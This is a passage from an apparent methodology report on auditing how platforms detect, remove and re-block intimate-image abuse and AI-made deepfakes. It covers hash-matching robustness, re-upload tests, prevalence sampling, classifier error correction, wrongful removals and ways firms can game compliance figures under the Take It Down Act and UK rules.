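A little tolerance would have changed the 23% a lot. The recompressed copies differed from their originals by only two or three positions on average, so a threshold of 30 would have caught nearly all of them. But the worst copy differed by 114 positions, almost as many as an unrelated picture would. McKeown and Buchanan found such outliers for almost every combination of system and alteration, so a test based on one or two pictures can be badly misleading.

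Perceptual matching works well when only the file has changed, but much less well when the picture itself has changed. Dalins and colleagues found the same with video. Facebook's video system recognised every copy they had saved at a lower quality, but performed poorly when the visible content changed.

These tests also leave out PhotoDNA, the Microsoft system that is the standard for detecting child abuse images. Microsoft restricts access to it, so outsiders have published little about how well it works.

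### What the US law means by identical copies

The Take It Down Act requires platforms to look for "known identical copies" but does not define "identical". If the word means a bit-for-bit copy of the file, exact matching is enough, and an image saved again at a lower quality falls outside the duty. If it means a picture that looks the same to a viewer, that image counts too, and the platform needs perceptual matching with a low threshold. The second reading fits the Act's purpose better, because apps often change a file even when people only share it. A copy that someone has visibly edited, however lightly, is hard to call identical on either reading.

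"Known" is ambiguous too. It could cover every copy of a known image, or only the copies the platform has already located. The narrower reading would make little sense of the duty to "identify" copies, because a platform that never searched would have nothing to remove. The FTC's guide supports the broader reading, since it assures victims that they don't need to report duplicates themselves.

Orrick advises platforms to consider whether their tools, including perceptual hashing, are sufficient, and to keep records of their efforts to find duplicates. An auditor should ask for those records, since a missed copy alone doesn't prove a breach.

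The duty to remove copies is clearest for those already online when the request arrives. To test it, the investigator posts the same file from several accounts, reports one post and checks the others 48 hours later. Copies uploaded after the request need a separate test, because the Act does not clearly cover them.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, goes further in its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026). The draft recommends perceptual matching for intimate images on many services, including high-risk services that mainly host pornography or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. Under the draft, services should check existing content within a reasonable time, and new content before users can see it or as soon as practicable afterwards.

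The measures took effect on 30 September 2026. A service can choose another method, but Ofcom (2026) expects the service to prove that the method is equally effective. The code accepts exact matching for videos if the service's list of hashes doesn't support anything better, so an audit should report images and videos separately.

### How to run a re-upload test

The test takes content that the platform has already removed and tries to post it again:

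1. Collect, say, 100 different images that the platform removed after a report. For intimate images, the same limits apply as for any planted content.
2. Wait for a fixed period, such as a week, so that the platform has time to add the hashes to its list.
3. Make one identical and one altered copy of each image. Use only the kinds of change that ordinary sharing and light editing cause, and choose them in advance.
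4. Post the copies from fresh accounts. A platform might otherwise recognise the account rather than the image.
5. From similar accounts, post comparable images that nobody has reported.
6. Record whether the platform blocked each copy, removed it later or left it up. Check from another account, since a post may be visible only to the person who posted it.

The unreported images in step 5 show whether hash matching blocked the reposts. If the platform blocks 98% of the reposted nudes and 95% of nudes that are new to it, it probably has a general nudity filter, and the test provides almost no evidence about its hash matching.

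Publishing exactly which changes got through would help people evade the system. The public report can group them into changes to the file and changes to the picture, and the platform and the regulator can have the details.

Suppose the test gives these results:

| Copies | Blocked at upload | Removed within 48 hours | Still up after 48 hours | Share blocked | Re-upload rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
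| 100 identical | 98 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 100 altered | 45 | 15 | 40 | 45% | 55% |
| **All 200** | **143** | **16** | **41** | **71.5%** | **28.5%** |

The platform could report that it blocks 98% of copies, which is the right figure under the wording of the Act, because the Act names only identical copies. Counting every copy, including edited ones, gives 71.5%. This is closer to what a victim experiences, because to her a lightly edited picture is the same picture.

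The 71.5% depends on the investigator's choice to alter half the copies. If only 20% of real reposts were altered, the platform would block 87.4% of all reposts (0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 45). If 80% were altered, it would block 55.6%. Nobody outside the platforms knows the real mix, so the separate rates for altered and unaltered copies are more informative than any average of them.

With 100 copies of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 93% to 99.8% for identical copies and from 35% to 55% for altered ones. These intervals assume 100 different originals, because 100 copies of one image would mostly show whether that image is on the list.

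In the table, a repost counts as successful if other people could see it at all. An investigator who is more interested in lasting harm can count only the 41 copies still up after 48 hours, which gives a success rate of 20.5%.

### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), a post by one of Facebook's lawyers, reports that people viewed the original video about 4,000 times before the company removed it. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies worldwide, blocking more than 1.2 million of them at upload. It removed the rest, about 300,000 by its own count, only after people had posted them (Just Security, *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting*).

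That gives a re-upload rate of roughly 20%. An audit that timed only the removal of the original would have missed the re-uploads.

The 20% rate counts only copies that Facebook found. If it missed another 100,000, the rate would be 25% (400,000 of 1.6 million). Repeated attempts also make the rate too low. Someone who is blocked nine times and succeeds on the tenth has a re-upload rate of 10%, although the video is online. Counting how many people eventually got a copy through would avoid this, but only the platform has the data.

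Altered copies caused much of the difficulty. Facebook found screen recordings harder to detect, so it added software that matched the audio. It also shared more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video with other companies through an industry group against terrorism. Stanford Law School's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* quotes a Facebook vice president who blamed a core group of people for repeatedly uploading versions edited to avoid detection.

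Far fewer people try to repost an intimate image of a private person, but the platform also won't assign a crisis team to stop them. The 20% figure shows that many copies got through even when a company was working as hard as it could, but it isn't a benchmark for other content.

### No field measurement for AI-made intimate images

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a field measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how often AI-made intimate images come back after removal. The closest test is the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, who timed the removal of AI-made nudes from X but did not repost them afterwards. The robustness tests above measure what the software can do in a laboratory, so they can't show whether a platform runs it on every upload, what threshold the platform uses or how soon it adds a removed image to its list.

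The re-upload rate also misses new AI-generated fakes of the same person. Someone whose fake nude of a colleague is removed can generate another in a different pose. The new image isn't a copy, so it won't match the old image's hash except by accident. A platform could therefore have a re-upload rate near zero while new fakes of the same person appear every week. An investigator who follows real cases should count these new fakes separately from copies of old ones.

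### Shared databases of hashes

A platform can only match images that are on its list. Shared databases let it block images that have never appeared on its service. The British charity SWGfL runs the main one for intimate images of adults, StopNCII. A person creates a hash of the image on their own device, so the image never leaves it, and participating platforms check uploads against the hash.

UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reported in November that StopNCII.org's database covered 2 million images, 97% more than in 2024, and had supported over 785,000 cases. The announcement did not include the number of matches, which is the figure an auditor needs most because the size of the database does not show how many uploads it stopped.

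Comparable schemes for child abuse material publish different kinds of totals:

| Scheme | What participants share | Latest total | What the total counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StopNCII | Hashes of adults' intimate images | 2 million | Images on the list |
| Internet Watch Foundation | Hashes of child abuse images | 3,224,085 | Images on the list |
| Lantern | Signals about accounts, links and content | Over 350,000 in 2025 | Enforcement actions |

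The Internet Watch Foundation total comes from its *All-time hash data*, and the Lantern total comes from the Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026). Lantern's figure comes closer to measuring results, but it counts closed accounts together with removed content and doesn't show how many of the actions involved copies.

Participation is easier to measure. The investigator lists the services where victims find their images and checks which ones use the database. Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* breaks down where people had shared the images, using data from the British helpline that SWGfL also runs. General pornography sites made up 26.8% of the locations, public posts on Instagram 8.4%, and private channels such as email and direct messages 19.6%. The UK code's matching measure covers only content that users communicate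 publicly, so it probably wouldn't reach about a fifth of these locations even if every service complied.

In its *Statement* (2026) on detecting intimate image abuse, Ofcom expects services to use a database at least as good as StopNCII. By late October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were adopting StopNCII and several others had blocked UK visitors. An auditor should count the latter separately, because their images are still online for everyone else.

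The databases depend on victims to add hashes, but victims of AI-made images often don't know the images exist. The helpline received only 63 reports about synthetic sexual images in 2025, and Mortimer thinks the real number is much higher, partly for this reason.

### Return to one platform and spread to others

A removed image can reappear on the same service or on a different one. Measuring each requires different data, and the platform that removed the image is directly responsible only for what happens on its own service.

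| Question | Data needed | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the image return to the same platform? | The hash of each removed image, and the time and outcome of every later match | The platform, or an outsider who runs a re-upload test |
| Does it spread to other platforms? | The same hash checked on several services, with the date of the first match on each | Participating platforms together, or a helpline that records every location |

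Suppose platform G removes 100 images. Over the next 30 days, 12 return to G and 30 appear on at least one other service, including 8 of the 12, so 34 images reappear somewhere (12 + 30 − 8). G's own log would record only the 12 that returned to G. G could accurately claim that 88% of the images it removed stayed off its platform, although about a third of the victims had to start the removal process again.

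To count a copy as spread, the investigator also needs to know when it first appeared. If it was already on another site before the removal, it didn't spread afterward; the victim or the helpline found it later. Part of what looks like spread may also be people moving between sites, which *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines.

Helplines have the best outside records, but their headline figures don't measure whether removed images come back. The Revenge Porn Helpline reported 20,841 images for clients who contacted it in 2025 and 4,165 for older cases, and over 94% have come down. If each copy counts separately, an image that returns three times and comes down three times adds three successes. The helpline could publish the number of distinct images and how many times it reported each one.

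A new UK law may provide better data. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, ministers must designate a register of intimate images and may later require internet companies to share hashes with it. If companies also had to report each match and its date, the register could be used to measure directly how the images spread.

### Estimating the cost of false matches

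A platform that wrongly matches a picture blocks an innocent person. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) lists the likely harms to that person as lost access to the service, lost income and lower placement in search results. One wrong entry on a shared list can cause the same mistake on every participating platform.

The risk of a false match grows with the length of the list. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend that services with millions of files allow at most one false match in ten million comparisons. At that rate, an upload has about a 1% chance of a false match against a list of 100,000 hashes, and about an 18% chance against 2 million, the size of StopNCII's list. To wrongly match only one upload in 10,000 against a list that long, a system could allow only one false match in 20 billion comparisons. This arithmetic probably overstates the risk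 for ordinary uploads, because most of the false matches in the researchers' test came from a product catalogue full of near-identical photographs.

Finding the true rate on a working platform requires checking samples by hand. *Dataset Collections* (2026) demonstrates this on medical scans. It checked 1,000 pairs that its software had flagged as duplicates and 4,000 that it had not. About 99% of the flagged pairs were real duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the unflagged ones, mostly those just beyond the threshold for flagging. That quarter isn't the miss rate for the whole collection, because each unflagged pair consisted of a scan and the closest candidate the software had found for it.

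An auditor with access to a platform could copy the method. Suppose that in one month the platform blocks 10,000 uploads as matches at a threshold of 30. It lets through another 50,000 because their closest distances are between 31 and 45.

| Group | Uploads | Sample checked | Real copies in the sample | Estimated real copies | Estimated other pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | 10,000 | 400 | 392 | 9,800 | 200 |
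| Just over the threshold | 50,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 3,000 | 47,000 |

About 200 people a month have a picture wrongly blocked by a false match, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90 to 390. The platform catches at most 77% of real copies (9,800 of 12,800), because some copies will be beyond a distance of 45, where nobody checked. Raising the threshold to 45 would catch 3,000 more copies but also block 47,000 other pictures, almost 16 for every extra copy. Sending those uploads to moderators instead would avoid the wrongful blocks but add 50,000 reviews a month and expose staff to more abusive images.

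The hashes on shared lists also need checking. Nobody at StopNCII sees the images, so a person could submit the hash of a lawful picture, by mistake or to silence someone. Under the UK code, a moderator should look at the first upload that matches an unverified hash. If the match is exact and the picture is not intimate image abuse, the service should take reasonable steps to have the hash removed from the list. The number of hashes removed this way is worth publishing alongside the number of matches.

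The code also asks services to review the balance between missed copies and false matches at least every six months and to keep a written record of how they set it. Ofcom can compare that record with its own samples of blocked and unblocked uploads.

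## Counting unreported content and wrongful removals

The removal measures described so far cover only content that somebody reported, planted or already knew about. A platform could meet every valid request on time while hosting thousands of fakes unknown to the people they depict. The measures also don't show how much lawful content the platform deleted by mistake. To estimate the size of either problem, an investigator needs a random sample and people to judge it.

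### Estimating what nobody reported

Prevalence is the share of content that breaks a rule, or the share of views that go to such content. The auditor draws items at random from everything on the platform, whether or not anyone has reported them, has two people judge each one against a written rule, and divides the number of violations by the size of the sample.

Suppose an auditor samples 100,000 of a platform's 50 million posts and finds 30 intimate fakes of real people. That implies about 15,000 across the platform, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10,000 to 21,000. If the platform's log shows valid requests for 1,500 of the fakes online on the day of the sample, about 90% have not been validly reported. Even at the low end of the interval, the unreported share is 85%.

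User reports can't replace the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), based on work at Pinterest, gives three reasons: many victims never report, people who look for banned content have no reason to report it, and rare categories produce too few reports to show a trend. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

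Intimate images are hard to judge because a reviewer can't tell from a picture whether the person consented. An auditor can be fairly sure about a fake of a well-known politician but much less sure about a nude of a stranger. It makes sense to count clear and possible cases separately and publish both totals.

Measuring rare content also takes very large samples. If 8 views in every 10,000 break a rule, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain about eight violations, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 0.16%. Estimating the rate to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 300,000 views.

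Platforms reduce the work by sampling more heavily where they expect violations, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose software rates 5% of views as high-risk. An auditor checks 2,000 of those and finds 60 violations (3%), then checks 2,000 of the other views and finds one (0.05%). The raw share is 61 of 4,000, or 1.5%, but weighting each group by its share of all views gives 0.05 × 3% + 0.95 × 0.05%, or about 0.2%. The ratings only affect which views get checked, so poor ratings make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. At Pinterest, this kind of sampling made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

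### Share of posts or share of views

Prevalence by posts and prevalence by views can differ greatly. In this invented example, a platform has a million posts with 100 million total views, and 1,000 of the posts are unlawful fakes.

| Who sees the fakes | Views of the fakes | Share of posts | Share of views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small groups | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| A mass audience, after a few go viral | 2,000,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

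Large platforms that publish prevalence figures mostly weight them by views. Facebook (2019) explained that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter its sample than one seen once, and compared the method to measuring air pollution. Weighting by views suits content like a fake video of a politician, which does more harm the more people watch it.

View-weighted figures are a poor measure of intimate image abuse. A fake nude that 30 classmates pass around adds 30 views to a total in the billions, but the girl in it may have to change schools. A platform could also lower its view-weighted figure by showing such images to fewer people while leaving them online. The share or number of posts is a better measure for intimate images, and an auditor with access to both kinds of figure should publish both.

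Outsiders usually can't compute the view-weighted figure at all, because only the platform has the log of views to sample from.

### What platforms publish

*Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) identified only Facebook, YouTube and Snap as publishing prevalence figures. Pinterest measures prevalence every day but keeps the levels confidential. The Meta figures below come from the company's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), and the YouTube figure comes from a 2021 review of its method.

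| Platform | Rule | Share of views | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | Adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.07–0.08% | April–June 2026 |
| Facebook | Violent and graphic content | 0.20–0.21% | April–June 2026 |
| Instagram | Violent and graphic content | 0.14–0.15% | April–June 2026 |
| YouTube | Any rule except spam | 0.17–0.19% | January–March 2021 |

Meta's nudity category covers nudity in general, and every figure counts breaches of the company's own rules rather than of a law, so none of these figures measures the prevalence of intimate image abuse.

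The figures therefore change when the rules change. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 after the company tightened its policy on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Loosening the rules can have the opposite effect. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a June 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which said that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta was meanwhile reporting steady prevalence in most areas. Both could be right, because in January 2025 Meta announced steps to allow more speech, and hateful comments that its rules now permit no longer count as violations.

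Measured prevalence also depends on who judges the sample. Instagram's figure for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to better training for reviewers. Facebook's figure for nudity fell by about 0.03 percentage points in the first half of 2026. Meta credits AI models that closed gaps in enforcement, but it had also announced in March that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, so some of the fall may come from the new way of measuring. To separate the two effects, Meta could have its old reviewers and its new system judge the same sample.

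Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to check how YouTube calculates its violative view rate. In *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), he called the method sound. YouTube sorts views into five groups by risk, samples about 4,000 a day and sends the videos to trained reviewers. In a made-up population resembling YouTube's, the estimate from one day's sample had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points around a true rate of 0.2%, too noisy to be of much use. Averaging the 91 days of a quarter reduces the margin of error to about 0.01 points, which matches the margin YouTube publishes.

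Barnett did not have the underlying data or code and did not evaluate the reviewers' decisions. The review is good evidence that YouTube's sampling is sensible, but it provides little evidence about whether the reviewers are right. An auditor who wants to check their accuracy should rejudge a few thousand of the sampled views.

### Correcting for an imperfect classifier

Judging hundreds of thousands of items by hand is expensive, so auditors increasingly let software do it. The software makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent items that it correctly leaves alone. The share it flags is a mixture of real violations and false alarms:

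observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the software has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity and flags 4% of a random sample, the true violation rate is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6%. Among 10,000 posts, about 256 are violations, and the software flags 205 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,744 posts, which is 195, so nearly half of its 400 flags are wrong.

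The answer depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if the software flags 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 98% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 98% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 98% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 99% | 3.8% |
| 80% | 97% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 96% | 0% |

An auditor who measures specificity on only 500 innocent posts will know it to within about 1.2 percentage points, so the true false positive rate could be anywhere from 1% to 4%. With 5,000 innocent posts, the range narrows to about 2% to 3%, not counting the other sources of error.

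The problem is worse for rare violations. Dobi and colleagues point out that if one view in 1,000 breaks the rule and the software wrongly flags one innocent view in 1,000, about half of its hits are false. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They also estimate the error rates on items drawn the same way as the main sample, because software that does well on a clean test set may do worse on what people see.

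False positives distort counts of rare content more than counts of common content, as the count of Grok's images described earlier shows. AI helped to label the sample of 20,000 images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. A false-positive rate of 1% would barely change the finding that 65% were sexualised. But the same rate for images showing children would produce up to 200 false hits, about twice the 101 that the campaign group counted, so people need to check every hit in a category that rare.

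### Deepfake forums before and after the law

Measuring prevalence on large platforms leaves out the sites where much of this material circulates. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, covers three such sites: the anonymous forum 4chan and two pornographic sites that they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

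The researchers looked at two events a week apart. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and on 5 May MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for deepfake pornography, shut down after a service provider dropped it. They counted weekly posts and newly active contributors from November 2024 to September 2025.

To estimate what would have happened without the events, they used a synthetic control. For each deepfake section, they built a mix of other pornographic sections on the same site, weighted so that it tracked the deepfake section before the events. The gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect. They then repeated the analysis as if each of the other sections had been the affected one, and checked how often a gap that striking appeared by chance.

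| Section | Average weekly gap after the events | Chance of a result this extreme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294 | 10% |
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 3.7% |
| Website A, deepfakes: new contributors | +111 | 3.7% |
| Website B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 2.0% |
| Website B, AI-generated: new contributors | +11 | 1.8% |
| Website B, fakes: posts | +17 | 54% |
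| Website B, celebrities: posts | −65 | 17% |

Activity did not fall, and in several places it rose. The 4chan result is weaker than the others because the test compared only ten sections, so its p-value could not go below 10%. 4chan had also been offline for eleven days just before the House vote. The researchers read the titles and text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts from 4chan's requests section, and 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. Most of the targets seemed to be private people, such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates.

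Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events moved activity around instead of suppressing it.

The evidence that activity didn't fall is stronger than the evidence that the events made it rise. Posting on Website A began to exceed its synthetic control in March, before the House vote and around the deadline for risk assessments under the UK's Online Safety Act. Better AI tools would also raise deepfake posting without raising activity in the other sections, and a synthetic control can't separate that effect from the law's.

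The data end in September 2025, eight months before the Act required platforms to remove anything, so the study tests the signal sent by a new law rather than the removal duty. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this signal was weak. It analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025, and found that many members knew about the laws but were unconcerned by them.

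The total amount of abuse can grow even as large platforms comply more. Website A appears to ignore all removal requests, and its domain and hosting records point to Belize. It could keep growing even if every company that received a letter from the FTC complied fully. Auditors can detect such growth with little effort by tracking weekly posts on a fixed set of these sites, as this study did.

### Advertisements for deepfake nudes

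Some harmful content never leads to a removal request because it doesn't show a victim. For example, an advertisement for a nudify app may show no victim, and the Take It Down Act gives nobody a right to have it removed. Meta's policies ban such ads, so an outsider can search for them and see how many Meta ran anyway.

Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026), published in September, found at least 11,336 such ads on Meta's platforms since February. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and took no action on the other 1,616. At least 5,909, or 52%, promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta.

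The 85.7% includes ads removed at any time, even any that ran for two weeks and reached their whole audience. Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, made the same point to Indicator and added that Meta keeps the revenue from the time an ad ran. Meta replied that criminals were adapting their tactics and that it would review the ads in the sample.

The 52% is the more useful figure because Meta already had the advertisers' names, so it doesn't depend on how well Meta's software spots new offenders. It resembles a re-upload rate for advertisers, but it measures the share of the ads found that came from known sources, whereas a re-upload rate measures the share of attempts by known sources that succeeded.

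Nobody knows how many ads the audit missed. Meta says it removed over 344,000 nudify ads between November 2025 and January 2026. An earlier audit, Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026), found 4,431 that had appeared since 4 December. The periods overlap only in part, and Meta's total may include ads that it blocked before anyone saw them. Still, the gap is so wide that Indicator's counts can serve only as a minimum, not as an estimate of the total.

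### Measuring wrongful removals

Over-removal means taking down content that is lawful and allowed. There are three practical ways to measure it, and each misses something different.

**Lawful control posts.** The investigator reports lawful pictures alongside unlawful ones, as in the earlier swimwear example, and counts how many the platform removes. This measures the share of reported lawful posts that are removed, which differs from the share of removals that are wrong. Suppose a platform gets 10,000 reports, of which 2,000 are justified. It removes the post in 95% of the justified cases (1,900) and 5% of the others (400). Of its 2,300 removals, 17% are mistakes, because unjustified reports were four times as common as justified ones.

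Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 400 people appeal, and it restores 160. The restored posts make up 1.6% of removals and 40% of appeals. The true error rate is probably between the two, because people who know they broke the rules seldom appeal, and many who did nothing wrong don't appeal either. The restoration rate also depends on who reviews the appeals. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that AI often handles appeals against mistaken bans by Meta's AI. If the second system makes the same mistakes as the first, the restoration rate will be low and could wrongly suggest that few removals were mistaken.

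**Samples of removed items.** The auditor draws a random sample of removed posts and reviews them again. If 50 of 500 were wrongly removed, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 13%. This is the best of the three methods because it doesn't depend on who complains, but the platform must keep removed posts and share them with the auditor.

Meta runs this last test on itself by having reviewers judge samples of removed content, sometimes with two people and a third to break ties, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). In the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. By mid-2026, the figures were about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram.

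Roughly one removal in ten was therefore a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also states that less than 0.1% of all content was removed wrongly. Both figures are accurate, but the second is a share of hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of which nobody had any reason to remove. Even 0.01% of 200 billion posts would be 20 million mistakes in three months.

Meta's figure is an average over most of its rules, so it doesn't show the error rate for intimate images. It also counts any removal that follows Meta's rules as correct, even when the post was lawful.

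### Deleted comments in Germany, France and Sweden

Outsiders can sample removed content only if they saved it before it disappeared. A think tank at Vanderbilt University did that for The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024). Its partners collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels run by media and politicians during two weeks in June and July 2023, and noted which ones vanished. Legal experts then judged several thousand of the deleted comments under national law. Truong and colleagues give the results by country and platform:

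| Country and platform | Comments that disappeared | Share of those that were lawful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, Facebook | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.5% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.2% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.2% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.1% | 94.6% |

The Future of Free Speech suggests that platforms, pages or channels may be deleting too much in order to avoid penalties. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the people running the page or the comment's author had deleted a comment. Only a quarter of the pages and channels published their own specific moderation practices, so in most cases the researchers couldn't check whether a comment had broken a local rule.

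Removing lawful content can also be justified. Spam and insults are mostly lawful, and a newspaper can delete them from its page with little harm to free speech. The 87.5% to 99.7% range is therefore an upper limit on wrongful removal by platforms, and the true rate is probably much lower.

The comparison between countries is mixed. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required platforms to delete obviously illegal content within 24 hours. France had no such law because its Constitutional Council had struck down a similar deadline. The lawful share was higher in Germany on both platforms, as critics of the deadline would predict. But Facebook comments disappeared half as often in Germany as in France, whereas a rush to delete should make them disappear more often.

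Truong and colleagues used the same data to estimate how much content is illegal. They multiplied the share of comments that disappeared by the share of those that were illegal, and got results from 0.002% on German Facebook pages to 0.9% on French YouTube channels. They call this an upper bound, but the true share could be higher because the estimate omits illegal comments that nobody deleted. Judging a random sample of the comments that stayed up would have let them estimate how many they missed.

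### Whether 48-hour duties cause over-removal

The argument that these rules lead platforms to remove lawful content rests on incentives. A platform risks a large fine for wrongly keeping an image, but no penalty under the Act for deleting a lawful one in good faith. Mchangama (2024), in *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden*, makes a similar case against the German law. Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights*, argues that such laws put freedom of expression at risk by delegating moderation to companies. Both write for the organisation behind the comment study.

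Defenders of the deadline can answer that hate speech is a poor comparison. Judges can disagree about whether a comment is illegal incitement, but an intimate image is usually easy to recognise, and the removal request comes with a signature and a statement about consent. Delay also harms only the victim, and in the simulation by Truong and colleagues, removal within hours prevented most of the exposure. Platforms also remove plenty of lawful content without a deadline, since Meta's error rate was one in ten when measured before the 48-hour duty applied.

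Deciding whether the person consented is harder for the platform than recognising the image, because a false request about a consensual picture looks exactly like a true one. The risk of over-removal is therefore probably highest for adult performers and newsworthy images, and low for the typical fake of a private person. That is a reason to sample those groups separately.

European lawmakers dropped fixed deadlines in the DSA. Truong and colleagues note that critics had attacked the earlier German, Austrian and French laws both as too strict and as too lenient.

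Data from before and after the 19 May 2026 deadline could settle much of the American dispute. An auditor would sample removed intimate images and other removed nudity, which the deadline doesn't cover, from both periods. Suppose the share of wrongful removals rises from 6% to 14% for intimate images and from 6% to 8% for other nudity. The deadline would account for about six of the eight extra points. With 500 items in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval on those six points would run from about 1 to 11, which would show an increase but give only a rough idea of its size. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and it will be possible only where platforms have kept the images they removed, or at least a record of why they removed them.

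## Which measures firms can game, and how to combine them

When regulators judge firms by a figure, firms have a reason to improve that figure, and complying better is only one way to do it. A platform can also change which requests it counts, which form people find first, or which cases an auditor sees. Most of these changes can also have innocent causes. An auditor can therefore use an odd pattern in the data to decide what to ask for next, but the pattern rarely proves bad faith.

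### Rejecting requests so that the clock never starts

In the earlier example, the platform received ten valid requests and removed six of the images within 48 hours, a compliance rate of 60%. Suppose it had also received four complete requests that its staff wrongly rejected as invalid, and that those images stayed online. It would then have met six of 14 valid requests, a compliance rate of 43%.

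The platform's records would still show 60%, although nobody had falsified an entry. If the staff had also rejected the four requests they failed to meet, the records would show a perfect score:

| Valid requests that staff rejected | Rate in the platform's records | True compliance rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 14 | 43% (6 of 14) | 43% |
| 4 of 14 | 60% (6 of 10) | 43% |
| 8 of 14 | 100% (6 of 6) | 43% |

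A platform can game the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline by demanding something the Act doesn't list, such as the official ID that X's older nudity form required. It can also send the victim a question at hour 47 and treat the answer as a new request with a new 48-hour deadline. Some questions are necessary, though, because a platform has to find an image before it can remove it.

The log would point to wrongful rejections if rejections and questions clustered just before the deadline, if the recorded reasons matched none of the four parts that the Act requires, or if people succeeded when they sent the same request again. A high rejection rate is weaker evidence, since some platforms attract more spam than others.

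The best counter is the audit described earlier, in which an outsider judges a random sample of requests again, including rejected ones. Victims' complaints to the FTC are a second check, because some will be about requests the platform never counted. Suppose the agency takes 50 complaints that include a dated copy of the request and looks each one up in the platform's log. If the log lists 30 as invalid and has no entry for another five, the agency has 35 cases to check against the statute. The agency can't estimate a compliance rate from the 50 cases, because people who complain aren't a random sample, but the five missing entries would show that the log is incomplete.

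### Steering people away from the form that counts

A platform can also keep its compliance rate high by making the legal form hard to find. Suppose 1,000 victims want an image removed, but only 50 find the Take It Down form and the other 950 use the ordinary "report" button beside every post. If the platform meets the 50 formal requests and ignores the 950 reports, its compliance rate is 100%.

Germany fined Facebook over a similar problem. Germany's Network Enforcement Act required large platforms to publish figures every six months on complaints about illegal content. Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report July 2018* (2018) listed 886 complaints, covering 1,704 posts, for the first half of that year. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019) says YouTube reported 215,000 complaints and Twitter 265,000. DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019) says the YouTube and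 Twitter figures cover a full year, but even half of YouTube's total would be more than 120 times Facebook's.

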